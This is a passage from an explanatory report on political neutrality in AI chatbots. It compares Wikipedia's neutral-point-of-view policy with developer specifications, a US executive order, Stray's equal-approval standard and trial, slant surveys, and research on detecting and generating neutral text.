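GPT-5 models scored roughly 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Answers to neutral prompts were close to objective, but charged prompts produced moderate bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

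None of the axes measures accuracy, so a model could calmly describe both sides of a debate, invent a statistic for one of them and still score well. OpenAI tests factual accuracy separately, but a separate test can miss bias in the errors, because a model that makes few errors may still make most of them in favor of one side. When nearly all the evidence supports one position, a proportionate answer mostly presents that position, so the grader has to decide which perspectives are legitimate before it can score the answer for one-sided coverage.

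*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reports a broader test covering the whole Model Spec, with 596 prompts checking 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking followed the rules in 89% of cases, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because the test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, the results show little about objectivity in particular. Guo and Wolfe call the test "low-resolution" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

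### Other developers and the US government

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people across political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a view in terms that people who hold it would recognize, a standard that resembles Nupedia's test of fairness.

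The constitution also rejects false balance. Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even when some people don't want to hear it, and be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This separates factual and moral disputes more explicitly than OpenAI's single formula of "acceptance and evidential support". As with OpenAI's models, businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults.

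Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tested even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model checked whether both answers were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and GPT-5 89%. Two equally persuasive essays pass even if the evidence favors one of them, so the test does not measure due weight.

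Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are shorter. Gemini is meant to present a range of views on contested political and moral topics unless the user requests a particular perspective. The guidelines have no detailed counterpart to Wikipedia's rules on how much space each view should get.

The US government has set its own standard for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, with two principles for LLMs. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White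 House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

Unlike OpenAI's bias test, the order covers accuracy. But it has no rule of due weight, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas", while Wikipedia's policy does not single out any ideology. The order applies only to federal purchases, though a company may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public. It lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a document like the Model Spec could count as evidence.

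## Can the neutrality of an answer be measured, and can models apply the policy?

One way to test whether an answer is neutral is to ask people who disagree about the question. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, turned this into a standard called maximum equal approval. Stray describes it as a "quantitative formalization" of Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

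### Maximum equal approval

People on each side of an issue read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their view, given that it may include other views too. Stray calls a yes "approval", though it doesn't mean the person agrees with the answer or would have written it that way. The best answer has the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible.

Suppose a city is considering a ban on cars in its center, and a chatbot could give any of three answers when someone asks about it. These figures are invented:

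| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the ban and mentions one objection | 85% | 30% |
| B: says the issue is complicated and stops there | 45% | 45% |
| C: gives the best arguments of each side | 64% | 62% |

Only B has equal approval from both sides, but more people on both sides approve of C. Stray wants the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides reach. That level is 62% for C, 45% for B and 30% for A, so the chatbot should give answer C. A developer could try small wording changes to close the two-point gap between the sides.

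Nobody could run a survey for every question. Stray suggests training a model to predict how each side would rate an answer, then using its predictions to tune chatbots. Developers already tune chatbots on predictions of which answers people prefer.

He rejected two simpler standards. One was objectivity. An answer can contain only true statements and still mislead people, for instance by leaving out key facts or using unrepresentative examples. Instructing a model to "just present the facts" doesn't specify which facts matter.

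The other was to train chatbots to have no effect on people's political opinions. Stray cites an experiment in which conversations with several LLMs made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train a model until this effect disappeared. But the training would penalize every change of mind, including one caused by a good argument, so the model would learn to hide the most informative facts or argue against them. For Stray, therefore, whether the shift toward Biden shows bias depends on whether good arguments or manipulation caused it.

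### Is this Wikipedia's policy in numbers?

Maximum equal approval matches one part of the policy well. Stray quotes a passage in which the test is whether editors can write articles so that "all the major participants" agree that their views are presented accurately and as completely as the context permits. Nupedia's authors had to pass nearly the same test in 2000. Stray uses a survey instead of the author's guess about what the participants would think.

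Stray's standard leaves out due weight. Wikipedia's editors consider how prominent a view is in reliable sources, while Stray asks whether many people hold it or whether it has consequences for many people. Once a group counts as a side, its approval matters as much as any other group's. For example, a tenth of a country might think a vaccine is dangerous while nearly all medical researchers think it is safe. If that tenth counts as a side, the answer has to satisfy as large a share of them as of everyone else, whereas a Wikipedia article could give their view a single sentence.

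Stray considers whether a chatbot asked about the shape of the Earth should give the best arguments for a flat Earth as well as a round one, and answers "Perhaps." He thinks it would normally be tiresome to hedge such a well-supported fact. But if the user believes in a flat Earth, he thinks the chatbot should include the best arguments for it, because leaving out the user's perspective would be disrespectful. He hopes the arguments for a round Earth would be more convincing. If an important policy debate depended on the question, he would consider showing the flat-Earth case to everyone.

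Wikipedia's article on the Earth leaves out the modern belief that the Earth is flat, whoever is reading. A chatbot that followed Stray could still tell every user that the Earth is round. However, if flat-Earthers counted as a full side, an answer that most of them found fair would probably be false balance.

Stray also used a small Llama model to generate three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One leaned toward no, one leaned toward yes, and the third gave arguments for both. He expects the third to come closest to maximum equal approval. It is more like the wording Wales proposed for Wikipedia's article than the wording the editors had chosen. Stray's moral argument is that people deserve equal respect even if their views are not equally good.

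He guesses that the best answer on Gaza might get only 20% approval from each side. One reason is the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people with strong opinions see even balanced coverage as biased against them. This lowers the scores without changing which answer wins if both sides are equally suspicious, but it can change the result if one side is much more suspicious. Under maximum equal approval, an answer that 20% of each side approves ranks above one approved by 19% of one side and 70% of the other. A group that understood this could withhold its approval until it got a more favorable answer.

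Someone also has to decide who the sides are. Stray calls this perhaps the hardest part of his proposal, and thinks it may be practical to survey only three to five groups per issue. He warns that an adversary could plant text in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is. On Wikipedia, the adversary would have to get the position into reliable sources.

### The 2026 trial

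Stray's project has since tested the idea on 7,434 people in the United States. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and sorted participants into two sides on each by their answer to a standard survey question. They then took 200 questions, ranging from neutral to highly charged, from Reddit posts.

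Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

Stray and colleagues made the definition more precise. They discard an answer if another one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other, which would eliminate answer B in the example about cars. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the average scores from the two sides. In theory, there is a single best level of equal approval if the frontier has no gaps and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other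 side does.

They also changed the main question. Participants said how strongly they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means neither agreement nor disagreement, and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. Questions about fairness, bias and the inclusion of the participant's view gave closely correlated results.

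| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other answer won on more than 15%. On average, people's approval of it was only 0.06 points lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Grok's usual answers did almost equally well with both sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other.

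Highly charged questions lowered approval, which matters because chatbot users don't always ask neutral questions. A few participants objected to balance itself. One wrote that there was "no place for school vouchers, period" and that the issue did not have two sides.

These results are good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer. They are much weaker evidence about due weight, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes over values on which the public is divided. For example, they asked about carbon taxes, where it is reasonable to give each side a paragraph of similar length, but not about whether the climate is changing, where it isn't.

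Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this for future work, but it would be easy to test by adding invented statistics to some answers and seeing whether approval falls. People may not notice a false figure, especially one that helps their own side.

They suggest choosing the sides with a method that groups people by their opinions. If a population of n people gets k sides, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. With four sides, a quarter of the population is enough. They say that this represents people rather than ideas, so a quarter of the public could secure a place for a belief that no reliable source supports.

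### Measuring slant

Other researchers have asked people which way an answer leans. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared answers head to head in 180,126 evaluations.

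On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times Google's. The models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-strongest perceived left-leaning slant. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

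One answer from an Alibaba model said that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Asking models to be neutral produced answers that people found less slanted and trusted more. This is encouraging for developers because adding an instruction is much cheaper than retraining a model.

Perceived slant is a weaker standard than equal approval, because a refusal to answer has no slant but may please nobody. Perceived slant also relies on a single left-right scale, and Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to it.

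Hall acknowledges the more basic problem that people may perceive a correct answer as slanted. He calls neutrality "not a panacea" and says that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should likewise state facts directly, even if many readers see them as partisan.

The Washington Post tried a different measure in June 2026. Its experiment, as Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains, tested whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political matters. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

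| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of cases. Arya's score is striking because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model with "conservative principles".

OpenAI's models leaned furthest left in the perceived-slant study, the 2026 trial and the Post's experiment. These used three different methods and tested successive versions, so the result is probably not an artifact of one test, even though OpenAI's own evaluation was more favorable. The other rankings are less stable. For example, DeepSeek looked neutral in 2025 and very one-sided in 2026, though the models and questions were different.

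A one-sided answer may be biased, or it may reflect one-sided evidence. To tell which, a researcher would have to check each answer against the sources. Forum AI came closer to this by grading chatbots on accuracy and choice of sources as well as bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave to questions about elections failed on at least one of these three criteria. Nearly 36% of all answers contained a factual error, so many of the others evidently failed on bias or sources.

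### Is true neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer can be fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and because their answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

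They recommend approximating neutrality instead, and describe eight ways of doing so:

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | It can confuse or frustrate the user |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
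| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The bias remains |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't personalize answers |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | Users may still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different biases compete | Users must compare them |

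Reasonable pluralism is the closest to Wikipedia's policy, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it can turn into false balance. Reflective neutrality is almost the opposite of the policy. It seems neutral only in that the developer treats every user's bias the same way.

One chatbot answer can still be fairer than another within a chosen range of views, as with Wikipedia's articles. Stray's standard compares answers in this way, though choosing the sides and giving them equal standing are still value judgments. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the eight techniques, recommends research on which ones users value. The 2026 trial partly answers that question for pluralism.

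Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used. For 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted direct answers without any balancing. GPT-4o gave these 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives in 68.8% of cases. Many of the answers presenting several perspectives would count as false neutrality under OpenAI's current rules. On ordinary political opinions, GPT-4o presented a range of views 99.3% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. All these models are now old, and GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own. Human checks of a small sample showed 75% agreement.

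### Can models recognize biased wording?

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's policy as its editors do. It used pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's edit history between 2004 and 2019. Each pair contained a sentence that an editor had flagged as biased and the same editor's neutral rewrite. The models had to label 300 sentences, half of them biased.

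The models' best accuracy in labeling sentences as biased or neutral was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the text of Wikipedia's policy in the instructions made no significant difference, and neither did ten examples of editors' decisions. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called too many of the sentences biased (83%), while Mistral Medium called too many neutral.

The models were better at spotting biased sentences that contained a highly subjective word, such as "brilliant", but such words occasionally caused errors. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called President Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labeled the sentence biased because of that word, although the sentence attributed it to the advertisement, as the policy requires.

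Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. It changed about 14 words per sentence on average, compared with fewer than four for the editors, and it added more words than it deleted. Where an editor had only deleted "unfortunately", GPT-4 also made many other changes.

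In a blind comparison, 147 paid online participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They may have been responding partly to GPT-4's general polishing, but some of its rewrites did seem to follow the policy better. For example, an editor had changed a statement that an herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another.

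The newest model in the study was a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, so the 64% is weak evidence of what models can do in December 2026. The test was also unusually hard because it treated one editor's decision as the correct answer, although editors often disagree and their practice changed a good deal between 2004 and 2019. It covered only wording. To test due weight, researchers would have to give a model a set of sources on a topic and compare the space the model gave each view with that view's prominence in the sources.

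Wikipedia editors report a similar gap between knowing the rules and applying them. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs for their edits. Experienced editors had the tacit knowledge needed to make the output fit Wikipedia's norms, but newcomers often lacked it and had their contributions rejected.

Poor detection would also undermine tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in which one model grades another for bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Graders with errors like these could make a neutral chatbot look left-leaning. Developers should check their graders against the judgments of people on both the left and the right.

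### Training models to write neutral answers

Google researchers had more success when they trained a model for the task. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) started with 300 questions and answers on controversial topics. Four writers produced the answers, some neutral and some deliberately slanted, and annotators scored them for neutrality from 0 to 5. The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 to imitate the 132 best answers. They also trained a second model to predict the annotators' scores, and rewarded PaLM 2 for answers that the second model scored highly.

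Before training, about 40% of PaLM 2's answers passed as neutral. Instructions alone raised this to about 80%, imitation to 97% and the reward stage to 99%. The reward stage had a larger effect on quality, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 60% to 85% and the share free of oversimplification from 69% to 91%. The model did equally well on 30 topics not in its training data. Gemini 1.5 graded the answers, and it had matched the human labels on the original 300 examples 95% of the time.

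The 99% was measured against an easier standard than Wikipedia's. Hoffmann and colleagues left out topics with a scientific consensus, so the model never had to reject a fringe view. They also put peer-reviewed studies "on equal ground" with widespread moral positions, to reduce polarization by making people feel represented. One answer on the drinking age scored 4 out of 5 although it attributed each position only to "people" and did not indicate how many held it.

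Hoffmann and colleagues say they did not address where the perspectives should come from. They summarize related work in which Chang and colleagues had a chatbot retrieve perspectives from a database and write its answer from those, then tested ways to detect whether the answer had invented material or left a perspective out. This makes omissions easier to catch, but only for perspectives that are in the database. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to include and how much weight each deserves.
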